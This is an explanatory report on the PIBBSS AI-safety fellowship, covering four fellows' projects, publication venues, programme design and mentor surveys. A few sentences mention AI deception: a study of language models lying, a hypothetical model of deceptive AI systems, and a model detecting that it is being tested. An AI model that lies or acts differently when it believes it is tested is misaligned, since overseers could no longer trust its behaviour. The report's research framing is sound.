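The clusters were smaller and less common in wider SAEs, which have more latents. A narrow SAE may have to describe a red circle with one latent for "red" and another for "circle", while a wide one can have a single latent for red circles. Clarke and colleagues found this trend reassuring because it suggests that a bigger SAE will mostly solve the problem.

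The evidence is weaker for the individual clusters than for the overall pattern. The researchers searched by hand for clusters they could interpret, so the examples don't show how many clusters make sense. The funding request listed causal interventions as a stretch goal. Without them, we know that the latents are active together but not that the model uses the combination. Clarke's view also seems to have shifted. In the abstract of the October talk *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) reported that only a subset of the clusters could be understood one latent at a time. The December write-up describes latents within clusters as "largely" interpretable on their own.

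Later research complicates the reassuring result about width. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that a narrow SAE mixes correlated concepts into a single latent, because reconstructing two concepts imperfectly gives a lower training loss than reconstructing one perfectly. The mixing occurred at every width they tested, from 128 to 65,536, and was worst at 4,096 and below. But wide SAEs have the opposite fault, known as absorption. A latent for American cities may fail to respond to "Detroit" because a more specific latent responds instead. Absorption would make the two latents fire together less often, but it would also make the general one harder to interpret. Some of the independence that Clarke found in wide SAEs could therefore be a result of absorption rather than an improvement.

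Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested composition more directly in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding the adjective should leave the latents for "shovel" active and activate some for "yellow". They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives before each noun, and counted how many of the noun's original latents were no longer active. Sufficiently wide SAEs had behaved as expected on artificial data with known concepts, but in natural phrases the set of active latents changed far more than a person would say the concept had. Clarke's tidy example of "most of" may therefore be unusual.

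Other researchers have begun to build the grouping into the tool. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun break a model's activity into multidimensional groups from the start, and report that most concepts in the vision models they studied need more than one dimension. This comes close to answering yes to Clarke's second question, though for images rather than text. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that neighbouring patches of an image are independent, which is different from assuming that latents active on the same token are independent. When they instead assumed that neighbouring patches tend to share concepts, their SAE recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings.

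Clarke has moved on from his original question, which others are now pursuing. The next post on his forum page, from July 2025, is about training models without damaging their alignment. He worked on a related method through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and *Gradient Routing* lists him as a research scientist at the AI Security Institute. The fellowship turned him from a cancer researcher into a full-time safety researcher.

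### Yevgeny Liokumovich: the small terms in a theory of learning

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, joined the same cohort. His earlier research was in geometry and included a proof, published with two colleagues in 2018, of how a certain sequence of areas grows in a curved space. During the fellowship he worked on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe statistical models whose best settings are not isolated points. AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks.

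A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ(w), which gives each possible setting w of the model's parameters a weight before any data arrive. After n examples, the learner gives more weight to the settings that predicted them well. Adding up the weights gives

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)) dw,

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of setting w on the n examples. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. It is low when a large volume of settings fits the data well. Watanabe showed that, under certain conditions,

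Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- nLₙ(w₀) is the total loss at w₀, one of the best possible settings.
- λ log n is the cost of complexity. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we demand a loss closer to the best. A solution with a small λ leaves more room for error in its parameters.
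- (m − 1) log log n is a small correction. The multiplicity m is a whole number that also describes the shape of the set of best settings, and the correction vanishes when m is 1.
- Rₙ is everything else: a part that stays about the same size however much data arrives, and smaller parts that fade away.

If a model predicts y as a × b × x and the true relationship is zero, any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form a cross rather than a point. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2. With 10,000 examples, λ log n is about 4.6 and the correction is about 2.2, which leaves a complexity penalty of 2.4. A textbook model with two parameters and a single best setting has λ = 1 and m = 1, so its penalty is 9.2, although counting parameters would make the two models look equally complex.

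PIBBSS reports that Liokumovich derived higher-order and constant terms of the free energy, so he was working on Rₙ. In ordinary models the constant part has been known for a long time. As the notes in *Singular Learning Theory* set out, it equals

−log φ(ŵ) − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det H,

where ŵ is the best setting, d is the number of parameters, and H describes how sharply the loss curves upward around ŵ. In the model above, the loss doesn't curve at all along the arms of the cross. The determinant of H is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the formula breaks down.

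The missing constant matters when two solutions tie on the larger terms. If their constants differ by 2, a Bayesian learner will favour one of them by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and more data will not change this.

Liokumovich also extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. The usual prior weights each parameter setting w in proportion to √det I(w), where I(w), the Fisher information, measures how much the model's predictions change when its parameters do. In an ordinary model that can represent the truth, I(ŵ) and the curvature H agree when there is plenty of data. The curvature then cancels out of the constant, which no longer depends on the best setting. Statisticians use this result to calculate how briefly a model can describe its data, and Liokumovich's project was titled "Minimum Description Length for singular models". In a singular model, the usual Jeffreys prior gives zero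 weight to the settings that are important in the theory, so it needs a replacement.

PIBBSS writes that he moved into an agenda suited to his interests and expertise, which suggests that he joined an existing line of research. But nobody has published an account of whether he or a mentor chose the question about the constant term.

The theory interests safety researchers because it might predict which solution a network will learn and when it will switch to another. In a talk summarised in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland compared AI with the steam engine, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. But Watanabe's formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Guillaume Corlouer, a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, checked the connection between the two in very simple singular models with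 one or two parameters. According to PIBBSS, training behaved as the theory predicts when it escaped from an ordinary region into a singular one. In other runs it seemed to get stuck in a singular region, an apparent conflict with the theory that a more exact constant for the Bayesian learner won't resolve.

PIBBSS links to a recorded presentation of Liokumovich's results but not to a paper. In late 2024 it expected him to keep working with researchers in the area and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. A year later, another group published work connecting minimum description length with singular learning theory. It is unclear whether that group used his result, or whether he went on to supervise any doctoral students in the field.

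### Gabriel Weil: a price for risks nobody can insure

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had written about climate policy, designed a liability framework in the 2023 PIBBSS cohort to make developers bear the cost of the risks they create by training and deploying advanced AI. It relies on strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, and on punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's losses.

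PIBBSS lists the project and its published paper but doesn't record who proposed the question or whether Weil was one of that year's fellows without a mentor. The question looks like one from his home field. Lawyers and economists have long asked how to deter harm when the person responsible will not always pay. In a well-known 1998 analysis, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if an injurer pays for only one injury in four, the damages should be four times the harm.

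A catastrophe caused by AI poses an extreme version of this problem. No company or insurer could pay for millions of deaths, and after a large enough disaster there might be no courts, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer little reason to be careful. Weil proposed collecting damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for and the accident indicates that something much worse could have happened.

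Suppose that releasing a certain system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million, and the company will never pay it. The same release carries a 5% chance of a smaller accident of a related kind, costing $40 million. Ordinary damages make the company face an expected bill of 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million. To add the missing $100 million, a court has to award punitive damages of

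$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion

whenever the smaller accident happens. The company's expected bill is then $102 million, which equals the full expected harm.

Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and would halve both risks. Under ordinary damages it saves the company an expected $1 million, so a company that cares only about money will not buy it. Under Weil's scheme it saves an expected $51 million.

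The scheme works less well if the company can prevent the smaller accident without preventing the catastrophe. A $5 million filter that hides early signs of trouble might also halve the number of lawsuits and save $51 million without making the world any safer. Courts would have to concentrate the punitive damages on accidents that companies could have prevented only by reducing the larger danger too. In a 2024 post, Weil asked technical AI safety researchers to help make such estimates. In these fellowships, other disciplines usually contribute to alignment research, but here technical researchers would be contributing to a legal question. The one-in-a-million figure is also invented for this example. Experts in a real court would disagree about it by a factor of a thousand or more, and the award would vary by the same factor.

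American law is a serious obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, so Weil's proposal would require changing the rules. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely permit an award of ten or more times the ordinary damages. The award in the example above is 50 times the ordinary damages. A limit of nine times would reduce it to $360 million, which covers only 18% of the catastrophic risk. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, which includes everyone who might have died in the catastrophe.

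The idea has attracted more policy discussion than action. Weil argued in the legal publication Lawfare that tort law, which lets victims sue for harm, should be the centrepiece of AI governance. Even much milder proposals have struggled. In 2025 the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its draft AI liability directive, which would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove that a company was at fault. No court appears to have awarded punitive damages to price an uninsurable AI risk. A supporter could reply that no suitable case has arisen, and that a legislature could still change the rules before one does.

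### Adam Shai and Paul Riechers: a predicted shape inside a network

Adam Shai trained as a neuroscientist and Paul Riechers as a theoretical physicist. They were research affiliates at PIBBSS rather than summer fellows, and their research question was clearly their own. When Shai announced their main result in April 2024, he said he had begun the work with a separate grant before PIBBSS supported it. Riechers also spent part of that time as a scholar at MATS.

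They brought computational mechanics, a branch of physics that James Crutchfield and colleagues have developed since the late 1980s. It deals with how much an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Suppose a hidden machine has two modes and prints a stream of letters, each either A or B. It prints A 80% of the time in mode 1 and 20% of the time in mode 2. After each letter, it has a 10% chance of changing mode.

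An observer who can see only the letters starts with a belief of 0.5 that the machine is in mode 1. After an A, this rises to 0.8. Allowing for a possible change of mode, the observer's belief about the next letter's mode is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second A raises it to about 0.84, and a B then brings it down to 0.55. In general, if the row of numbers η holds the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, then after seeing letter x the new belief is

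η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine prints x and moves from one given state to another. The 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

An observer's belief about which mode the machine is in can be plotted as a point on a line if there are two modes, or in a triangle if there are three. For some three-mode machines, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and Riechers predicted that a neural network trained only to guess the next letter would contain this pattern, because keeping track of the hidden mode is the best way to guess.

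Together with Sarah Marzen, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS, they trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on the output of such a three-state machine. They ran many sequences through the trained network, recorded its internal activity after each letter, and calculated the correct belief at that point. Then they looked for a linear map, a combination of stretching, rotating and shifting, to turn each record of activity into the matching belief. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal, which emerged gradually during training.

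A network that had learned only the probabilities for the next letter could produce a similar picture. The researchers therefore used another machine, in which different beliefs can give identical predictions for the next letter but different predictions for later ones. The last layer of the network did not clearly separate these beliefs, but the researchers could recover them from the activity of all the layers combined. The network had evidently kept information that it didn't need to predict the next letter.

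The result is unusually clean because a theory predicted the shape before anyone looked for it. It also depends on the researchers having built the machine themselves. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, or therefore calculate the correct beliefs for a commercial language model and look for them inside it. If a method existed for commercial models, safety researchers could investigate what a model believes about its situation, including whether it thinks someone is testing it.

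Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski worked with them and Daniel Filan to explain why real networks differ from the ideal pattern. A transformer processes the earlier letters in parallel, whereas the formula above updates the belief one letter at a time. They showed that parallel processing distorts the ideal pattern and that they could predict the distortion.

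Simplex also gave Levinson a scholarship and computing time for a project close to Clarke's. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains SAEs whose latents overlap less. A small second SAE is trained to rebuild each latent's direction from a few shared components, and the main SAE is penalized for every latent that is easy to rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, with slightly lower accuracy. Separate latents for "too" in "too hot" and in "me too" replaced a single latent for the word. But with a much stronger penalty, the correlation rose and the reconstruction became much worse. Levinson suspects that some latents share structure because the concepts they represent do, which fits Clarke's examples.

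Nora Ammann acknowledged that these ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them. Computational mechanics had more than 30 years of theory, and two researchers already knew it well, so the support probably helped them test an existing theory on a new kind of system.

### How the four compare

Weil's project was the most novel for alignment researchers, although its main tool is a standard argument in the economics of law. Shai and Riechers studied the familiar question of what a network represents, using a method that hardly anyone in alignment knew. Liokumovich's mathematics is demanding and his result may be new to everyone, but he seems to have joined an agenda that others had set. Clarke used the field's most popular interpretability tool and measured something its users had mostly taken for granted.

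Ranking the projects by their relevance to safety gives a different order. Weil's proposal is the only one that a legislature could in principle adopt as it stands, and it would apply directly to the companies that build AI systems, but almost no one with the power to adopt it has done so. Clarke's result can already change how a researcher labels a latent. How much that matters for safety depends on the future of SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues cite studies in which simpler methods were better at detecting concepts. The belief-state work would be highly relevant if it extended to real language. Liokumovich's constant term is furthest from practice because, like the theoretical projects of 2022, it can help safety only through other research. Other people would have to turn it into a measurement and then show that the measurement predicts something dangerous.

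The two kinds of steering don't correspond neatly to either order. Clarke met regularly with a mentor and worked on a problem the field recognised, while Shai and Riechers brought their own problem, and both projects led to further research. We can't say what would have happened if Bloom had let Clarke choose a question about gene networks, or if a mentor had told Shai and Riechers to study SAEs. We can't make even a rough comparison for Weil and Liokumovich because we don't know who chose the question.

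All four are also known successes, chosen after the fact. PIBBSS picked Clarke and Liokumovich for its own list of highlights from a cohort of 12. Ammann chose Shai and Riechers to illustrate what the programme does well. Weil's project stands out from the 2023 cohort partly because he published it, while another of the 18 fellows submitted no written work. By tracing successes, we can show how an idea moved from one field to another, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, someone would have to draw projects at random from each cohort's full list and follow them for several years, even if the projects ended with the summer.

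## Reports, support staff and places to publish

Anyone can follow these four projects because the researchers published their results or presented them in public. Few fellows from the first PIBBSS cohort had done either by the end of summer 2022. The organisers were pleased with the progress of several projects, but other researchers could read very little of the work.

### Why fellows wrote so little in 2022

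When the PIBBSS organisers published their review, a reader asked why they hadn't linked to the projects they praised. An organiser replied that some teams had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, while others were still working and wanted to publish something more mature. Some were checking whether their ideas could do harm if they spread. A few projects mainly informed the mentor's own research and might never lead to a publication. PIBBSS had also chosen to let fellows and mentors decide the form of their output.

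These are mostly good reasons, but the organisers also suspected that fellows were responding to academic incentives. Suppose an ecologist joins the fellowship a year before finishing her doctorate. Her thesis committee will count a paper in an ecology journal and probably ignore a forum post. She needs a complete result for the journal, so she doesn't share the rough idea that an alignment researcher could have corrected in July. She may also choose a question that interests ecologists, and model a food web when she would have learned more about AI by studying a group of language models. If a thesis chapter is due in August, she'll have less time for the fellowship. A fellow without a mentor would feel the same pressure, because it comes from the people who will decide on her degree and her next job.

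Peer review is also slow compared with a 12-week fellowship. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a separate timetable for alignment papers at its 2026 conference. Full papers were due on 1 August 2025, and those that passed the first round received a final decision on 8 November, 14 weeks later. Even if a fellow had submitted a finished paper on the first day of the programme, the fellowship would have ended before the decision. Work for readers in a fellow's original discipline can take much longer. Sandbrink and colleagues began a study of motivation in learning systems during the 2022 fellowship and published it at a cognitive science conference in 2024.

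PIBBSS planned to encourage fellows to release intermediate results. It also planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives, but this could exclude some of the scholars the programme most wants, since someone with a promising career in biology usually needs to satisfy other biologists.

### Three reports, a shared office and a symposium

In 2023, fellows wrote project reports at the start, middle and end of the summer. The reports described their research goal, plan and progress so far. They also included a theory of change, which explains how a result could make AI safer, and a pre-mortem, in which the writer imagines that the project has failed and works out why.

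The hypothetical biologist who studies mimicry could use such a report to plan her market model of deceptive AI systems. She already has a goal and plans to finish a simple version by July. Under theory of change, she might write that regulators could use the answer to decide how many systems to test. For the pre-mortem, she asks how the model could mislead them, and she may realise that a company can copy a successful system overnight, much faster than hoverflies can reproduce. She would then have found a serious weakness before building anything, without anyone telling her what to study. She could also miss it, because a pre-mortem relies on what its author already knows.

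The theory of change has some influence on a fellow's choice of question. If she can't think of anyone who would use the answer, she has a reason to change the project. A fellow in agent foundations may have only a long and speculative account of how her work would help, and might be tempted by a project that is easier to justify.

The organisers thought the reports helped fellows manage their research and produce more and better work for others to read. PIBBSS made two other changes that year. Fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer, then spent six weeks together in Prague, where the programme provided an office and accommodation. The organisers believed this contributed significantly to the research and to fellows' understanding of AI risk. The summer ended with a public symposium, which about 170 people attended. It gave fellows a natural end point, brought their ideas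 to other researchers and, in the organisers' view, tended to help with whatever fellows did next.

The organisers were considerably more excited about the 2023 research than about the previous year's. But they had introduced the reports, the residency and the symposium together, while also paying more attention to output and admitting more experienced fellows, so any of these changes could explain the improvement. The 2022 review also had no list of outputs to compare with the one for 2023.

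Reports and a symposium take little staff time. Two organisers ran the whole 2023 programme on about one and a half full-time jobs between them, with some outside help on applications, reading groups and software. A suitable mentor has to be a specialist in the fellow's subject, but the organisers could read a plan and ask sensible questions about it without that expertise.

The symposium also suits fellows with academic careers, who can present an idea in September and still submit the paper to a journal later. In its review of the 2024 cohort, PIBBSS linked to recorded talks for 11 of the 12 fellows but to a paper or post for only four, although several others were preparing publications. However, a talk is harder to check than a paper, and Yevgeny Liokumovich's derivation, for example, is difficult to assess from a recording.

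PIBBSS kept the reports and the symposium in 2024 and extended the residency to the full three months, but it cut the closing retreat to save money. The organisers later decided that they had underestimated the value of a clear ending. For the Cape Town cohort, PIBBSS (2026) has promised opening and closing retreats, a shared office and a final symposium.

### Help with the research itself

Fellows can also get help from staff who have no research agenda for them to join. PIBBSS calls this research facilitation. In 2022, fellows had weekly check-ins, and some received much more individual support than others. In 2023, organisers met fellows occasionally and commented on drafts. In 2024, PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel as a dedicated programme director, who also arranged events with researchers working in London. Other programmes divide the work similarly. Fellows at Pivotal Research (2025)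 have research managers as well as mentors during their nine weeks in London working on AI safety and governance.

A facilitator can tell a fellow that a plan is too ambitious for three months, or introduce them to someone who has tried something similar, but few facilitators could check a proof in singular learning theory or find the error in a training script. In 2024, feedback from fellows and mentors included a request for more technical support with experiments. The need had probably grown as more fellows worked with current AI systems.

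A shortage of engineers can also influence which question a fellow chooses. A philosopher who wants to test whether a language model can report accurately on its own internal states might spend half the summer getting the software to run. If nobody can help, the philosopher has a good reason to choose a question that needs no experiment. An engineer therefore gives the fellow more freedom to choose a question, even if the engineer has no opinion about it.

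PIBBSS has offered engineering help to the researchers it supports for longer periods. In a funding appeal, it said that senior theorists often lack experience with machine-learning code, so it pairs them with experienced engineers and teaches them good coding practice. It claimed to have significantly improved the quality and speed of Adam Shai's experiments. PIBBSS had reason to emphasise its own contribution there, but Lucas Teixeira did become a co-author of Shai's main paper.

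The appeal also described giving newcomers personal guidance to refine ideas that would otherwise be misguided. This is useful if the staff are right about which ideas are misguided. It also steers newcomers' research, and they may find this harder to notice than when a mentor gives them a list of projects.

### Affiliates with their own agendas

After the 2022 fellowship, the organisers began considering a longer programme for people who could already work independently. In autumn 2023, PIBBSS invited applications for research affiliates, offering $5,000 a month. Affiliates had to write a report every quarter, attend roughly quarterly retreats and be committed to making AI safer. They could usually talk to a staff member every two weeks and get help with offices, computing and conference travel.

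Affiliates set their own research direction, but PIBBSS decides whom to support. It looked for deep expertise, a strong understanding of AI risk, evidence of good judgement and a promising line of research. After six months, it decided whether to extend the appointment. Affiliates have much more freedom from week to week than fellows in a typical mentored project, but they may have to defend their whole agenda twice a year. Day-to-day contact with Teixeira, who worked with them as both research manager and collaborator, can also influence them. Teixeira had helped run Refine, which relied on similar feedback, before joining PIBBSS.

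This arrangement can attract people who would be unlikely to apply for an apprenticeship. Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 papers on complex systems and related subjects, had seen little AI research that he wanted to join. He changed his mind after attending a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 and became an affiliate. Affiliates who already know the field can also finish work quickly. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, and Dombrowski started and finished a study of lying in language models during the first affiliate cohort. A workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it in 2024.

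PIBBSS roughly estimated that adding an affiliate for six months cost $50,000 and adding a fellow for three months cost $30,000. The affiliate cost about $8,300 a month and the fellow $10,000, so independence doesn't seem to cost more per month. The difficulty is finding people who can use independence well and paying them for long enough.

The programme seems to have shrunk. PIBBSS had six affiliates when it made the funding appeal, but its call for the 2025 fellowship mentioned only three technical researchers on six-month terms. According to *Affiliate Program*, an undated, unofficial copy of the organisation's web page, PIBBSS is not actively enrolling new affiliates. The page lists pay of $6,000–10,000 a month and drops the requirement for previous experience in AI safety.

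### The Iliad residency and fellowship

PIBBSS and Iliad, which supports applied mathematics for AI alignment, tried a much shorter program in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. It was open mainly to researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science who had a doctorate or were working towards one. PIBBSS (2025) said each resident would work with a mentor and finish with a detailed research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply for another 6 to 24 months of funding.

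The call listed 35 possible topics, which were generally not binding. The organisers marked 20 as more developed, where residents might join an existing team, and left the other 15 for residents to develop. For example, a resident could join established work on debate between AI systems or start new work on irrational preferences. A mentor helped to shape the proposal in both cases, but residents had more room to set the direction on the less developed topics.

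Under this design, nobody needs to finish a paper in six weeks, which removes one of the problems from 2022. But the proposal has to persuade a funder, who can end a line of research that a journal's reviewers could only delay. A mathematician who no longer worries about reviewers may start to worry about what the UK AI Security Institute wants to fund.

Iliad has since replaced the residency with a month-long taught course called the Intensive and a mentored fellowship of about three months. The extra time should let fellows produce results as well as plans. According to the Effective Altruism listing for a late-2026 cohort, fellows still develop new research directions and a proposal, with support from established mentors. Iliad (2026) added three cohorts that start in October, November and December, because it expects very capable AI soon and wants to bring people into the field quickly.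 The first lasts 11 weeks and the other two last 14, with places in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Iliad gives its fellows a good deal of freedom, but it chooses them from a narrow group. It selects applicants for its autumn programmes by estimated mathematical strength (Iliad, 2026). A physicist can bring a question from physics, but an anthropologist with an equally good question would probably not get in.

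### Who judges work between two fields

A fellow who finishes a paper still has to decide where to send it. If the biologist completes her model of deceptive AI systems, reviewers at a biology journal will ask what it adds to the theory of mimicry, while readers of an alignment forum will ask what it predicts about language models. She could satisfy either group by cutting the part that interests the other.

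The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal, found problems with every existing outlet. Traditional journals are slow, and their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are somewhat faster but favour short-term performance gains, and often don't accommodate work outside conventional computer science. Workshops accept good alignment research, but a workshop paper counts for little in an academic career. On forums, a popular post can get detailed criticism within days, but most posts get no expert review, and universities don't reward the experts who provide it.

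In the 2024 discussion of Ryan Kidd's grant, von Stengel argued that the lack of a venue primarily for basic research was holding this kind of work back. Von Stengel wanted relevance to safety to remain a main concern in choosing research, but also wanted people outside the AI safety community to help judge it.

Philosophers already had better places to publish than most. The CAIS fellowship had led to a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, and LMU's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) introduced a journal that covers decision theory and the philosophy of AI and charges authors nothing. That journal could suit a paper on incomplete preferences but not one on army ants.

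The Alignment Journal, whose parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS), is the closest thing so far to what von Stengel asked for. The journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors want claims that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem can meet this standard, as can a conceptual argument precise enough to be proved wrong. The editors also welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the author can explain the failure. A fellow whose analogy from biology failed for an interesting reason could therefore have something to publish.

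The scope still favours some home fields over others. The Alignment Journal particularly welcomes computational mechanics, statistical physics, decision theory and moral philosophy, so Shai and Riechers's research would fit easily. For now, it is unlikely to review papers on cognitive science or AI governance, which probably rules out Gabriel Weil's proposal on liability. It also rejects reports of findings from inside a model unless they include a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Matthew Clarke's study of sparse autoencoders might have needed a more theoretical argument under that rule.

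An accepted paper must also be among the most valuable things for at least some alignment researchers to read now. That is a reasonable test for an alignment journal, but it leaves the final judgement of value with the field's existing interests, which von Stengel had hoped to balance with other people's. The organisers do want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and they plan to pay them. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would receive

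$100 + $20 per page,

doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 = $1,200. The reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and of who should read it. Such a summary could help a biologist and an alignment researcher find the parts of a paper that matter to each of them.

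The organisers tested payments and summaries on papers from ODYSSEY, Iliad's 2025 conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper. Authors and reviewers rarely clashed over the summaries. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. When the organisers described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the scheme.

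Authors normally have to post a public preprint before submitting, so other researchers can read the work without waiting for a decision. This would have helped with the delays of 2022. Publishing in the journal may do less for a fellow's career, because it is new and a hiring committee in physics or biology has no track record to judge it by. Some committees may also discount a PIBBSS fellow's paper because PIBBSS and the journal have the same parent organisation, although the senior editors decide on papers. Authors also can't publish the same work again elsewhere, so a physicist who needs a paper in a physics journal must choose between the two journals or find enough new material for a second paper.

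## What fellows and mentors say about their experience

Fellows and mentors can say whether the arrangement suited them long before their project has produced anything for editors and funders to judge. PIBBSS has surveyed both groups, but its public reviews give counts only for mentors' responses. For fellows, it has published quotations and a general statement that they were satisfied.

### Small surveys of mentors

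In 2022, 10 of the 14 mentors answered PIBBSS's survey. Six considered the fellowship a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two considered it equally good. By implication, the other two considered it worse.

PIBBSS reported on different questions in 2024. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine were at least "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. Most also considered mentoring more useful than their typical work, though PIBBSS gave no count. The public review doesn't give the total number of mentors, so readers can't work out how many didn't respond.

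| Cohort and answer | Mentors | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: equal or better use of time | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| 2022: strictly better use of time | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| 2024: outcome rated 7/10 or higher | 6 of 8 | 41–93% |
| 2024: at least somewhat likely to mentor again | 8 of 9 | 57–98% |

A Wilson interval is the range of true proportions that would make the survey result unsurprising. If a fraction p̂ of n people give an answer, the ends of the interval are

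[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 of 10 this comes to (0.992 ± 0.314) ÷ 1.384, or about 49% to 94%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 55% to 105%, which includes impossible values.

If researchers repeatedly picked ten mentors at random from a very large pool and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true proportion for the whole pool. So the 2022 result is consistent with a pool in which anywhere from half to nearly all of the mentors are content.

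PIBBSS's mentors were not a random sample, however, and the formula can't correct for the four who didn't answer. The share who thought the summer was a good use of their time could be anywhere from 8 of 14 (57%), if all four were dissatisfied, to 12 of 14 (86%), if all four were satisfied. Not answering doesn't always mean a mentor was dissatisfied. Peter Eckersley, one of the mentors, died near the end of the programme.

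Several searches found no published survey of the 2025 cohort or the summer 2026 cohort, which finished only last month.

### Mentors who had little to do

The 2023 review from PIBBSS gives no counts, but it quotes mentors at some length. One mentor thought the project had gone almost as well as it could have, "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance". That mentor's fellow sent pages of mathematical and philosophical ideas every week. The mentor of the neuroscience project said that in meetings the fellow mostly reported the week's findings, while the mentor offered encouragement, resources and introductions.

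Other mentors valued what they learned. One mentor's fellow proved a theorem connecting whether an agent would stick to its earlier plans with whether it would want to keep its own way of making decisions, and the mentor listed this among the benefits of the summer. Another mentor was glad to have two people to discuss ideas with, because almost nobody at the mentor's university worked on alignment. A third mentioned the exposure to unusual backgrounds. Mentors could get all of these benefits without choosing a fellow's research question.

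It is tempting to conclude that fellows do better when mentors leave them alone. But mentors may also leave fellows alone because they are already doing well. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that close guidance raises every project's rating by one point. Strong fellows score 8 without it and 9 with it, while weaker fellows score 5 and 6. Mentors naturally spend their time where they think fellows need it:

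| | Strong fellows | Weaker fellows | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 8 fellows, scoring 8 | 2 fellows, scoring 5 | 7.4 |
| Close guidance | 2 fellows, scoring 9 | 8 fellows, scoring 6 | 6.6 |

A survey of these 20 fellows would find that the closely guided ones did 0.8 points worse than the others, even though guidance helped every one of them.

Mentors' ratings probably also reflect how easy a fellow was to supervise. Mentors may give higher ratings to a fellow who brings finished mathematics each week, and so takes up little of their time, than to one who struggles for a month and then learns how to do research, even though the second fellow may have gained more from the programme.

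Inexperienced fellows struggled in 2022, which supports the idea that independence suits some people better than others. Mentors and weekly check-ins evidently didn't give them enough structure. But they could have had more structure without a mentor choosing their research question. A smaller project or a deadline every two weeks might have helped them just as much.

### What fellows valued

In the quotations PIBBSS published from 2023, fellows wrote more about the people around them than about who chose the research question. One counted five new research collaborators, two new engineering collaborators, and about 30 new people they would feel comfortable approaching with a research question. Another said that a concrete project, experiments on language models, gave their learning a purpose and showed them what full-time alignment research was like.

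A third fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during about six weeks in the Prague office. This fellow valued being encouraged to contribute immediately and having access to people who could comment on both the details and the overall value of the work. Comments on overall value are a form of steering, since a fellow who hears that a question matters little will probably change it.

Fellows can also be satisfied with a negative result. One fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience can't be applied directly to interpretability, and that some may not be useful there at all. That is useful for a neuroscientist to learn in three months, and a fellow who learns it could report high satisfaction without producing a paper.

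In 2024, fellows praised the London office for its meals and for the atmosphere of many people working intensely. PIBBSS also listed three requests from fellows and mentors: a closer cohort, more structured support after the fellowship and more technical help with experiments. None of these requests concerned mentors imposing a research question or failing to suggest one. This is only mildly reassuring, because the organisers wrote the summary and may not have asked about it.

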